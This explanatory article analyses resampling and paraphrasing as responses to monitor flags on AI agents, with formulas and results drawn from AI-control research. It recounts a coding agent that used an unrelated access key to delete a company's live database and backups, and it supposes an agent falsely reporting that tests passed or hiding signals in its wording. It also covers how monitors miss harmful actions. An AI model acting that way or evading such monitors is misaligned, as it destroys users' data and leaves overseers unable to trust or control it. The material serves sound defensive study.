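# Resampling and paraphrasing suspicious AI outputs

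## What a monitor's flag says and what can be done about it

Resampling and paraphrasing are two ways to respond when an automated check flags an AI output as suspicious. Resampling discards the output and has the same model produce another from the same input. Paraphrasing has a second model reword the output while keeping its meaning. The output may be an answer in a chat, but the harder cases come from agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and write to other agents, often for hours with nobody watching each step. Companies that offer such agents now run automated checks on them, and those checks make mistakes. How to respond to a flag depends on how often the check errs and what kind of output it flagged.

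### Each output is one draw

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In its example, after "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To generate text, the software picks one word at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and computes new probabilities for the next word. After "all", "the" has a probability of 0.77, so about 34% of runs continue with "all the" (0.44 × 0.77). Multiplying the probabilities of every word in an output gives the probability of the whole output, whether it is a long report or a one-line command.

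For a given input, the model defines a probability distribution over outputs, and each output it produces is one draw from that distribution. The harm rate, h, is the probability that a draw for that input is harmful. A single harmful draw proves that h is above zero, but it can't show whether h is 0.01 or 0.99, and much of what follows depends on that difference.

Resampling is useful only if the second output can differ from the first. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable word, so a second output should in theory be identical. In practice it may differ, which Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces to server load. Servers process requests in batches, the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes different orders give slightly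 different sums. These accidental differences are a poor substitute for real sampling, so resampling requires a temperature above zero.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A monitor is a model or program that scores an AI output for suspicion before the output takes effect. The operator picks a threshold, and a flag means that the score is above it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) formalises the same arrangement with a score that estimates safety, so the alarm goes off when the score drops below the threshold.

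Such a monitor has a miss rate, m, which is the share of harmful outputs it lets through, and a false alarm rate, f, which is the share of harmless outputs it flags. Lowering the threshold for suspicion reduces m and raises f. Schirmer and colleagues run the monitor on outputs with known labels and choose the most sensitive threshold that keeps f under a set limit, with a correction for sample size. Their guarantee on f holds only as long as the labelled outputs resemble the ones in deployment. The resulting m depends on how informative the monitor's score is. In one experiment, a small model solved mathematics problems and "unsafe" meant a wrong solution. With f limited to about 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of the wrong solutions when it used scores from a model built to check each step, but only about half when it used scores from the solver's own confidence in its words.

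Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the same trade-off. In its "auto mode", a monitor replaces the user in approving commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first has flagged. Together, the two stages lowered f to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, but raised m to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. That 17% is nine missed actions, and with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as permission.

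### Why most flags are false alarms

Both m and f describe the chance of a flag when we already know whether an output is harmful. An operator who sees a flag needs to know the chance that the flagged output is harmful, which also depends on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are harmful. For example, an agent might take 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, under a monitor with m = 0.2 and f = 0.05.

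| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

Of some 508 flags, 8 are real. That is 1.6%, or one in 63. With b for the base rate, the general formula is

$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{b\,(1-m)}{b\,(1-m) + (1-b)\,f}$$

A flag is still useful, since it raises the probability of harm about sixteenfold, from a very low 0.1% to 1.6%. Halving m to 0.1 barely helps, because the monitor catches only one more harmful action and the share of real flags rises to 1.8%. Cutting f to 0.005 instead raises the share to 14%, and f would have to be 0.0008 for half of all flags to be real. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate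 is the limiting factor. At Anthropic's measured rates, the same 10,000 actions would produce about 8 real flags and 40 false ones, so roughly one flag in six would be real.

Measurements on agents support this arithmetic. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that check the record of an agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken it over. One detector scored 0.879 on the usual measure of ranking quality, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With attacks in 2% of sessions, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only how many of the harmless sessions looked like attacks moved the share of alerts that were real between 3.9% and 11.7%. So f depends on the traffic as well as the monitor, and a figure from one deployment may not carry over to the next. Abbasi and colleagues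 also audited eleven published evaluations and found test sets in which 16% to 86% of the samples were attacks or anomalies, far more than a company is likely to see in its own logs.

A monitor can look much better in testing than it will be in use if harmful cases are more common in the test. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching agents that misbehave, 8.1% of the test cases are harmful. A monitor built on a language model catches 95.4% of them and flags 5.6% of the harmless cases, so 60% of its alerts are correct. A monitor that matches fixed patterns catches 86% of the harmful cases but flags 78% of the harmless ones, so only 9% of its alerts are correct. If one action in a thousand were harmful, even the language-model monitor would be correct in only 1.7% of its alerts.

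These rates apply to each output, and an agent produces many outputs. If each harmless output independently has a 5% chance of being flagged, a session of 20 harmless outputs has a 64% chance of at least one flag. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) describes this problem in an experiment where one agent pressed another, over many rounds, to reveal a secret. A monitor on the second agent's internal activations, with a threshold that flagged 5% of benign calls to the model, caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. But halting the agent at any flag would have stopped most of the benign episodes.

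OpenAI's description of its own deployed monitor fits these numbers. Its developer page, *Misalignment monitoring*, says that a flag is a reason for someone to review what the agent did, but does not prove that the user broke policy or that the agent departed from its instructions. The monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, so the page advises developers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* similarly tells users that a pause does not necessarily mean the agent made a mistake. Neither page gives a miss rate or a false alarm rate.

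### What can follow a flag

The useful responses differ for actions and messages. An action, such as deleting a file or making a payment, changes the world directly, while a message has its effect through the person or model that reads it. Replacing a suspicious action therefore helps only if the monitor checks it before it executes. Claude Code's monitor does this for commands. OpenAI's runs alongside the agent, and OpenAI warns that an action may already be complete when the monitor raises a concern, and that stopping the request will not undo it.

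The bluntest response is to block the output and release nothing. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*, the documentation of a software library for checking model outputs, lists several variants: return an empty response, raise an error, drop the offending field, or substitute a corrected value. Blocking stops all 8 harmful actions that the monitor in the table flagged, but it also stops about 500 harmless ones. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much each block disrupts the task. An agent can often continue after losing one command, but few long tasks would finish if every flag ended the session.

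The evidence for sending flagged outputs to a person is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and they had to approve routine commands as well as suspicious ones. Passing on only the flagged outputs would reduce the number to review from 10,000 to about 508. But only one in 63 of those would be a real case, so the reviewer would still spend nearly all their time approving harmless work, which is when attention seems to fade.

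The remaining responses all try to get a usable output without involving a person. Retrying means telling the model about the flag and asking for another output. The "re-ask" option in the Guardrails AI library does this by sending the model an error message that names the offending words. Auto mode also retries, giving the agent the denial, the reason for it, and an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. Anthropic argues that this makes false alarms tolerable, since each one leads to a single retry instead of ending the whole session. After three denials in a row, or twenty in total, the software stops the agent and calls in the user, or ends the process if there is no user to call.

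Resampling also discards the flagged draw and asks for another, but from the same input, with no mention of the flag. The difference from retrying matters because a model's probabilities depend on everything in its input. Adding a notice about the flag changes the input, and so changes the distribution and the harm rate. The new rate may well be lower, because an agent that misjudged what its user wanted now has a correction to work from. But if the model is pursuing the harmful result, the notice gives it information about what the monitor catches. Resampling leaves the distribution as it was, so the second draw has the same probability h of being harmful as the first, and a short formula in h, m and f gives the harm that gets out after several draws. This requires the software to remove the flagged draw from the agent's transcript before drawing again, since leaving it there would change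 the input.

OpenAI tells developers not to retry a blocked workflow automatically. Read literally, this advice also rules out automatic resampling. OpenAI says the developer should stop sending actions and have someone compare what the agent did with the intended work. If that person can't tell whether it is right to continue, the OpenAI help page advises leaving the task stopped.

Paraphrasing uses a second model, rather than the original one, to reword a message while keeping its meaning. Here, "meaning" is what the message says or does, and "wording" is the choice of words, order and format that expresses it. Resampling replaces both, while paraphrasing replaces only the wording. Two examples show how much this difference matters.

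### A deleted backup and a report between agents

The first example is a coding agent whose next command would delete a company's backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes a similar incident from April 2026. A Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, when it hit a problem with its credentials. By the founder's account, the agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to make one call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The call deleted the live database and its backups, and Railway did not require confirmation. Railway later said it had restored the data.

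Suppose a monitor had flagged that call before it ran. Resampling would return the agent to the same point, with the same credential problem, and draw another command. If the agent chooses deletion in 2 draws out of 10, the replacement has an 80% chance of being harmless, and the task goes on. If something in the situation leads the agent to choose deletion 19 times out of 20, the replacement will almost certainly be another deletion, which the monitor might miss. One run isn't enough to tell which case PocketOS faced. Paraphrasing wouldn't help in either case, because a reworded command that does the same thing still deletes the files. If a second model changed the command so that the backups survived, it would be editing the action, which is a different remedy.

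In the second example, one agent tests a piece of software and sends a report to another agent, which releases the software if the results are good. The report can do harm through its meaning, for example by stating that every test passed when three failed. An accurate report can also do harm through its wording, if the phrasing and layout carry a signal that affects the receiving agent and that a human reader would not notice. Resampling replaces both the claim and the phrasing, but the new report comes from the same distribution and may have the same fault. Paraphrasing disrupts the signal in the wording but keeps any false claim, because a faithful paraphrase preserves what the report asserts.

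Harm that lies in an output's plain meaning is easy to produce in experiments. In Raghav's development episodes with one open model, Qwen3-32B, most of the leaks went straight into a channel that the agents shared, and 44% were the agent's reply at the end of its turn, which a filter on tool calls never receives. The secret in the main scenario was an access token, and a paraphraser told to preserve a message's content is likely to copy the token.

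In auto mode, the monitor reviews a subagent's whole action history when the subagent, an agent given part of the task by the main agent, finishes its work. If the monitor flags the history, the software adds a security warning to the subagent's results and passes them on unchanged. The protection then depends on how the receiving agent responds to the warning.

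## Resampling until the monitor accepts

Resampling recovers work that blocking would throw away, but it also gives the monitor more chances to miss something harmful. The balance depends on h, m, f and the number of draws the operator allows.

### The procedure

The operator chooses a monitor, a threshold and a maximum number of draws, N. For each input, the software then runs these steps:

1. Draw one output from the model and hold it, so that it has no effect yet.
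2. Score the output with the monitor.
3. If the score is at or below the threshold, release the output and stop.
4. If the score is above the threshold, discard the output, restore the input exactly as it was, and return to step 1.
5. After N flagged draws, abstain.

With N = 1, this procedure is the same as blocking. A larger N matters only when the monitor flags the first draw. So at the same threshold, resampling releases every harmful output that blocking would release, and sometimes also releases a harmful output from a later draw.

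### The release formula

The monitor can accept a draw in two ways. Either the draw is harmless (probability 1 − h) and raises no false alarm (probability 1 − f), or it is harmful (probability h) and the monitor misses it (probability m). Adding the two gives the acceptance probability:

$$s = (1-f)(1-h) + mh$$

For harm to get out on the third draw, the monitor must flag two draws and then miss a harmful one, which has probability (1 − s)² × mh. Summing the same expression over all N draws gives a geometric series:

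$$P(\text{harm released}) = mh\left[1 + (1-s) + \dots + (1-s)^{N-1}\right] = \frac{mh}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The fraction mh/s is the share of accepted draws that are harmful. The part in brackets is the probability that the monitor accepts at least one draw. Replacing mh with (1 − f)(1 − h) gives the probability of a harmless release. The software abstains with probability (1 − s)^N. The derivation assumes that the draws are independent and that h, m and f are the same for every draw.

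*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for a model that answers questions and a verifier that accepts or rejects its answers. Iyengar's procedure makes all N draws first and then picks at random among the accepted ones. The proof gives each draw a random arrival time. A random pick among the accepted draws then has the same distribution as the accepted draw that arrives first, so stopping at the first acceptance is right equally often and takes less computation. In Iyengar's simulations on programming-contest problems, stopping at the first acceptance reached about the same success rate with 5% to 25% less computation.

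### A worked example

For an input with h = 0.1 and a monitor with m = 0.2 and f = 0.05, s = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.875.

| Policy | Harm released | Completed harmlessly | Nothing released |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10.0% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Blocking (N = 1) | 2.0% | 85.5% | 12.5% |
| Up to 2 draws | 2.25% | 96.2% | 1.6% |
| Up to 3 draws | 2.28% | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| No limit | 2.29% | 97.7% | 0% |

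Blocking accounts for the whole reduction in harm, from 10% to 2%, and resampling then raises harm slightly. But blocking leaves one task in eight undone, and unlimited resampling completes nearly all of those, finishing about 43 more tasks for each extra harmful release. Most of this benefit comes from the second draw, and the average is only 1.14 draws per task.

The monitor correctly flags 8% of first draws as harmful and wrongly flags another 4.5%, for a total of 12.5%. Although most flags are correct, resampling works well here because the next draw still has a 90% chance of being harmless.

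That depends heavily on h. With the same monitor, the trade becomes much worse as h rises:

| Harm rate h | Harm released, blocking | Harm released, no limit | Completed, blocking | Completed, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 2.3% | 85.5% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 17% | 47.5% | 82.6% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 65% | 9.5% | 34.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At h = 0.9, each extra finished task comes with almost two extra harmful releases. At h = 1, every output is harmful, so unlimited resampling ends only when the monitor wrongly accepts one.

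### Persistent harm and correlated errors

When h = 1, limiting the number of draws reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. The acceptance probability s equals m, so the release formula becomes 1 − (1 − m)^N. Every flag is correct, but the software responds to each one by drawing again, which gives the monitor another chance to miss. With m = 0.2 and a limit of five draws, harm gets out 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% of the time, against 20% for blocking.

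The 67% figure assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. Draws for the same input tend to resemble one another, so a monitor that catches the first harmful draw will often catch the others too. If it always gives all five draws the same verdict, a harmful draw gets through 20% of the time, the same as with blocking. Partial correlation falls in between. If the monitor misses 80% of harmful draws on a fifth of tasks and 5% on the rest, its average miss rate is still 20%, but with five draws a harmful one gets through on 38% of tasks. Correlated misses therefore make resampling less dangerous when harm is persistent, though never safer than blocking.

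False alarms cause a different problem when they are correlated across draws. Some legitimate tasks, such as deleting old backups, look suspicious however the model does them, and a low N matters most for these. Suppose that 5% of tasks always trigger a false alarm when the model does them properly and the other 95% never do, so the average f is still 0.05. On the suspicious-looking tasks, only harmful draws that the monitor misses can pass. With h = 0.1 and m = 0.2 as before, five draws complete 92.9% of all tasks, instead of 97.7%, and release harm on 2.5%. With no limit, harm rises to 7%, because the software keeps rejecting good work on the suspicious-looking tasks until a harmful draw passes.

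An operator who doesn't know the correlations can still bound the risk. Each draw has probability mh of being harmful and missed, so the probability of releasing harmful output with N draws is at least mh, the same as for blocking, and at most N × mh. In the worked example with three draws, that is between 2% and 6%. The bound is not very informative when h is near 1 and N is large, but it may be enough for two or three draws at a low harm rate.

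### The precision ceiling

More draws make it more likely that the monitor accepts something, but they do not improve what it accepts. As N grows, the probability of a harmless release approaches (1 − f)(1 − h)/s and stops there. Iyengar calls this limit the precision ceiling, precision being the share of accepted outputs that are good. In the worked example the ceiling is 97.7%. The same limit is easier to see in terms of odds:

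$$\frac{\text{harmful releases}}{\text{harmless releases}} = \frac{h}{1-h} \times \frac{m}{1-f}$$

With this monitor, the odds that a released output is harmful are 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, times the model's original odds, however many draws the operator allows. Blocking rejected outputs without resampling releases 20 harmful outputs for every 855 harmless ones. Unlimited resampling releases more of both in the same ratio. Only a better monitor, a different threshold or a model with a lower harm rate can change that ratio.

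Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already stated this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, in response to hopes that a weak model could match a strong one by retrying until its work passed a check. They had models resample solutions to HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, until a program passed the benchmark's own unit tests, then used a larger set of hidden tests to check whether the program was correct. Programs from weaker models more often passed the unit tests but failed the hidden ones. For some of these models, even unlimited draws could not match the accuracy of a single draw from GPT-4o.

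Replacing the model can also reduce harm more than any amount of resampling. In the second table, a model with h = 0.5 releases harmful outputs 17% of the time under unlimited resampling, while a model with h = 0.1 and no monitor does so 10% of the time.

But replacing the model also changes m. Iyengar found that wrong programs pass HumanEval's original tests more often when a more capable model wrote them, with rates ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with what Stroebl and colleagues found. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but a fixed set of tests is less likely to catch them. For checks that give a score, resetting the threshold for each model may solve the problem. Iyengar compared wrong mathematics answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model under 19 scoring models. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers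 passed more often under 16 of the 19. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set the threshold separately for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. An operator who upgrades an agent and keeps the old threshold could therefore be relying on an outdated m.

### Why later acceptances are worse

Tasks have different harm rates, and those that reach a tenth draw are not typical. If every task had the same harm rate, the tenth draw would be as likely to be harmless as the first.

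Stroebl and colleagues model this with easy and hard programming tasks, using rates they measured for Llama 3.1 8B. 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. A draw produces a wrong program 13% of the time on easy tasks and 87% of the time on hard ones. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so 16% of programs that pass on the first draw are wrong. The share rises to 42% when the first pass comes on the second draw and 58% when it comes on the third, because most easy tasks pass on the first draw and nearly all the tasks left by the third are hard.

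That can make further draws harmful even if computation is free. In an experiment with 200 programs per task, Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program and subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five draws or fewer for each of the four Llama and Code Llama models. With a high enough penalty, it was better not to attempt the task. Wrong acceptances rose steeply with more draws for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference.

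*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted, and found more false acceptances among problems that had needed more tries. Language-model judges underestimated the number of false acceptances. An operator who uses a second language model to audit outputs accepted after many tries may therefore undercount the false acceptances too.

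In the earlier example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. If every action had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful, unlimited resampling would release about 2.1 harmful actions. But if the ten harmful actions came from ten situations in which the agent does harm on every draw, five independent draws would release 6.7 of them. Blocking releases 2 on average in both cases, so an operator can't tell from its blocking record which result to expect from resampling.

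### Using the extra draws to tighten the threshold

At the original threshold, resampling completes more tasks than blocking but is no safer. An operator can give up some of those extra tasks for safety by making the monitor stricter. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers m from 0.2 to 0.05 and raises f from 0.05 to 0.30. In the worked example, blocking would then complete only 63% of tasks, which few operators would accept. Resampling with up to five draws would complete 98.6% and release harm 0.8% of the time, with an average of under 1.6 draws. That is better on both counts than blocking at the original threshold, which completes 85.5% of tasks and releases harm 2% of the time.

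Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, used this method with an extremely strict threshold. A small language model wrote the next sentence of fan-fiction stories, and a sentence counted as harmful if a character was physically harmed in it. The software drew up to 100 sentences and released nothing if a classifier rejected them all. People labelled 2,447 of the 100,033 story continuations in a test set (2.4%) as injurious. The first version of the classifier missed two of these, so m was below 0.1%, while f was 25.5%.

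Blocking at that threshold would have discarded a quarter of the harmless sentences. Resampling caused almost no loss of quality. People comparing filtered and unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones 49.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that 3.0 injurious sentences per 100,000 got through, compared with about 2,400 without the classifier. The release formula gives a similar figure, 2.8, from the same m, f and average h, but an estimate based on two misses is very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 7. Three later versions of the classifier, with more training on difficult examples, had estimated rates between 2.2 and 4.9, too close together to rank.

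The average acceptance rate understates how many draws resampling takes. The classifiers rejected about 25% of randomly chosen sentences but 50% to 60% of the sentences drawn during resampling, because some stories needed far more draws than others. The low miss rate also applied only to ordinary stories. People who deliberately wrote injuries to get past the classifier succeeded in less than an hour on average. Resampling is also easier with stories, where almost any harmless sentence can come next, than with a coding agent, which may have only a few acceptable next commands.

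Results on software engineering tasks suggest that the best threshold depends on how many attempts are available. Iyengar used records of an agent that fixes reported bugs, and a language model scored each fix. With one attempt per bug, releasing only fixes that scored above 0.5 lowered the share of bugs solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the check rejected good fixes and the agent couldn't try again. Iyengar's planning method therefore used no check for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. The method aimed to solve as many bugs as possible, with no extra penalty for a bad fix. An operator worried about serious harm would want a strict check from the first attempt, even though it would reject some good fixes.

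### First accepted or best of N

An alternative, called best-of-N sampling, is to make N draws every time and release the one with the lowest suspicion score. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that, under one condition on the monitor's scores, releasing the first accepted draw is at least as good as best-of-N for the same average number of draws.

Their terms need translating because their verifier detects correct answers, whereas a monitor detects harmful outputs. Their "true positive" is a correct answer that the verifier accepts, which corresponds to a harmless output that the monitor passes, so their true positive rate is 1 − f. Their "false positive" is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, which corresponds to a harmful output that the monitor passes, so their false positive rate is m. The model's accuracy corresponds to 1 − h.

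Each threshold gives one value of m and one of 1 − f. Plotting 1 − f against m for all thresholds produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The threshold is so lenient at the curve's top right that everything passes, and so strict at its bottom left that almost nothing does. The condition in the proof is that the curve is concave, which roughly means that a lower suspicion score is never a worse sign than a higher one. Dorner and colleagues then compare best-of-N with resampling at the threshold where the first acceptance takes N draws on average.

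If the monitor is perfect and each draw is harmful with probability h = 0.5, best of two releases a harmful output 25% of the time, when both draws are harmful. Resampling until the monitor accepts also takes two draws on average, but it never releases a harmful output. It stops after one draw half the time, which offsets the inputs that need three or more. Best-of-N takes N draws on every input, even when the first draw was already good.

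Stopping early also helps when the score measures general quality. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats the choice of when to stop drawing as a standard search problem in which each draw uses some compute. Its adaptive rule matched best-of-N's quality scores with 15% to 35% fewer draws on two collections of user requests.

Best-of-N still has practical advantages. The operator knows the number of draws in advance and can make them all at once, while the number needed for a first acceptance varies from task to task. Best-of-N also always returns an output. In Iyengar's software engineering data, choosing the highest-scoring fix solved more bugs than using any of the fixed thresholds when the agent had two or more attempts. That comparison gave both methods the same maximum number of attempts and counted abstaining as a failure, so it does not contradict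 the proof.

Best-of-N always returns an output, which is a serious weakness in a monitor. When every draw is harmful (h = 1), it releases harm every time, whereas resampling with a threshold can abstain. More draws can also make best-of-N worse if the ROC curve is not concave. The curve could have this shape if harmful outputs were concentrated among the lowest suspicion scores, as they might be if a model were trying to look harmless. An operator could reduce the first problem by adding a threshold to best-of-N and abstaining when even the least suspicious draw scores above it.

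With enough draws, the two methods reach the same accuracy. Dorner and colleagues show that this limit depends on the ratio (1 − f)/m at the strictest thresholds. Suppose that these thresholds accept harmless outputs 20 times as readily as harmful ones. At h = 0.1, the odds that a released output is harmless are then 9 × 20 = 180 to 1, so about 0.6% of released outputs are harmful under either method. If some threshold accepts a few harmless outputs and no harmful ones, the harmful share approaches zero. Iyengar's precision ceiling applies to one fixed threshold, whereas Dorner and colleagues tighten the threshold as the number of draws grows. More computation can therefore improve safety until the monitor's scores no longer separate good outputs from bad.

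### Why a few draws don't predict many

Resampling is hard to test with little compute because its performance depends on the strictest thresholds. When the first acceptance takes only one or two draws on average, the threshold is lenient, and the test measures only the top right of the ROC curve. Performance with many draws depends on the bottom left. Dorner and colleagues prove that the top right of the curve places almost no limit on the bottom left. For any accuracy measured up to some number of draws, there are scores that match the measurements but lead to zero accuracy with more draws, and others that match them and lead to 100%. If the curve is assumed to be concave, accuracy can't fall, but in general it could still do anything from not improving further to reaching 100%.

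Results are much more predictable with a fixed threshold, because an operator who knows h, m and f can use the release formula to calculate them for any N, as long as the formula's assumptions hold. But m is hard to measure at a threshold so strict that misses almost never happen. Ziegler and colleagues needed 100,033 labelled examples, and their best and worst classifiers still differed by only one missed sentence.

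Dorner and colleagues tested their results on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and the harder MATH500. Qwen3 and Llama models wrote the answers and also acted as verifiers, rating each answer from 0 to 10. For a few questions, the team drew and scored 1,000 answers each, estimated the ROC curve, and used it to predict the accuracy of both methods. The predictions were close. In one example with a small Llama model, the prediction errors stayed below one percentage point, and the first accepted answer was consistently better than best-of-N even though the ROC curve was not fully concave. On a GSM8K question answered by a small Qwen3 model, best-of-N gave almost identical results for different verifiers up to three draws, but the results differed with more draws.

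They also ran both methods on the full test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B writing the answers and two larger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, as verifiers. Resampling stopped after at most 25 draws, and a question with no accepted answer counted as wrong. On both sets, the first accepted answer was more accurate than best-of-N at the same average number of draws, but best-of-N caught up as that number increased. On GSM8K, the two verifiers looked equally good with few draws, but a gap appeared with more, so an operator who tested them only with few draws could have chosen either one.

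These experiments support the mathematics well, but the wrong answers in them are ordinary mistakes. An agent trying to get a harmful action past its monitor could behave quite differently, and its mistakes need not be independent across draws. Iyengar's formula does not model that dependence either, and Iyengar warns that near-duplicate draws could bias the formula's predictions, especially when N is large.

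### Direct tests on agents

In *Ctrl-Z* (2025), Bhatt and colleagues combined resampling with analysis of an agent's earlier steps. This cut the agent's rate of successful harmful actions from 58% to 7%, with a 5% loss in useful work. Because the methods were combined, the result does not isolate the effect of replacing a flagged action. A 2026 follow-up found that, in its worst-case test, running the least suspicious sample was no safer than using the samples only as information.

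## Harm that varies between draws and harm that persists

Whether another draw is worth making depends on whether the harm is variable or persistent. Variable harm appears in some draws for an input but not others, while persistent harm appears in all or nearly all of them.

Whether harm varies or persists depends on both the model and the input. The same agent might delete backups in every draw when the disk is full and in no draw when the disk has space. How close the harm rate h must be to 1 for the harm to count as persistent depends on how many draws the operator allows. At h = 0.9, five draws have a 41% chance of including a harmless one (1 − 0.9⁵). At h = 0.99 the chance is 5%, so the harm is persistent for an operator who allows five draws.

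### Six causes and what a fresh draw does to them

Resampling works best when the harmful command is a careless mistake. An agent that clears temporary files may occasionally include a folder it should keep, but most of its draws name the right folders, so a fresh draw usually removes the mistake. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe the same pattern in answers to factual questions. When they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, even though the instructions were identical. They call such errors confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, because they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

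An instruction to "clear out the old backups" might mean those older than a month or all except today's. If the model's draws split between the two readings, another draw may take the right one. But if an agent wrote the wrong reading into its plan ten steps earlier, that plan is part of the input to every new draw. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports a related effect in four small Qwen3 models. When one fabricated claim directly followed another, the model's draws varied 28% to 34% less in meaning than they did for the first fabrication in the run. If agents behave the same way, returning to the step before the misreading should work better than redrawing the latest command, though it can't undo actions the agent has already taken.

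A model with a false belief gives most of its probability to a wrong answer, perhaps because a misconception was common in its training data, and a fresh draw will usually repeat that answer. But a wrong answer alone is weak evidence of such a belief. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examined nine models trained to follow instructions. In 16% to 47% of wrong answers, the model had given at least 20% probability to the first word or word fragment of the right answer, and the share rose with model size. Some of these answers would be right on another draw, though probably fewer than the figures suggest. In about 80% of these cases, the model began correctly and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith", and the probability of "Adam" counts towards both names.

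Sometimes the model has the right information but the question doesn't elicit it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term "semantic illusion" for a wrong answer from a model that can correctly answer the same question or an equivalent one. If the model answers correctly only when the question is reworded, the error persists under resampling, which reuses the original wording.

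A misleading document causes the same difficulty. Suppose the agent has read an outdated page stating that a folder of backups is safe to delete. Resampling reuses exactly the same input, including the page. The page may influence some draws less than others, so h need not be 1, but every draw starts from the same false information until someone corrects or removes the page.

A trained disposition lies in the model's weights and can affect every input that triggers it. Training can also make errors more persistent. Yeom and colleagues studied cases where a model chose a wrong opening word despite giving substantial probability to the right one. In Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the average probability of the wrong word rose from 0.31 in the smallest model to 0.57 in the largest. In versions without that training, it was about 0.30 at every size.

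Yet a disposition can also produce harm that varies between draws. If training has given an agent a tendency to cut corners in one draw in five, h is 0.2 and resampling will usually produce a sound output. The tendency remains in the model and will appear again in later tasks, so an operator who counts only released outputs may never notice it.

### Why ten tries achieve less than the average suggests

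Iyengar measured how much persistent failure matters on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, using wrong answers as a stand-in for harmful outputs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves an average problem 27% of the time. With ten tries per problem, it gets at least one right answer for 61% of problems. If every problem were equally hard, that figure would be 1 − 0.73¹⁰ ≈ 96%. It is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

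As with the easy and hard programming tasks earlier, most of the problems left after a few failures are hard ones. In the extreme case, a model that always solves 27% of problems and never solves the rest also has an average of 27%, but extra tries gain it nothing. For any mixture of harm rates,

$$\text{average of } h^N \;\ge\; (\text{average of } h)^N$$

The left side is the true chance that N draws are all harmful, and the right side is the chance an operator would calculate from the average alone. With ten draws on MATH, the true chance is 39% and the calculated chance is 4%.

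Few of these failures occur on every draw. Iyengar's samples come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which drew 10,000 answers per problem. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% after 100 draws to 98.44% after 10,000, leaving two unsolved. But finding the rare right answers takes a near-perfect check. When Brown and colleagues chose answers by majority vote or with a scoring model, the largest gain in the share of problems answered correctly over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A majority vote picks the most common answer, so if the model's most common answer is wrong, more draws make the vote more likely to pick it.

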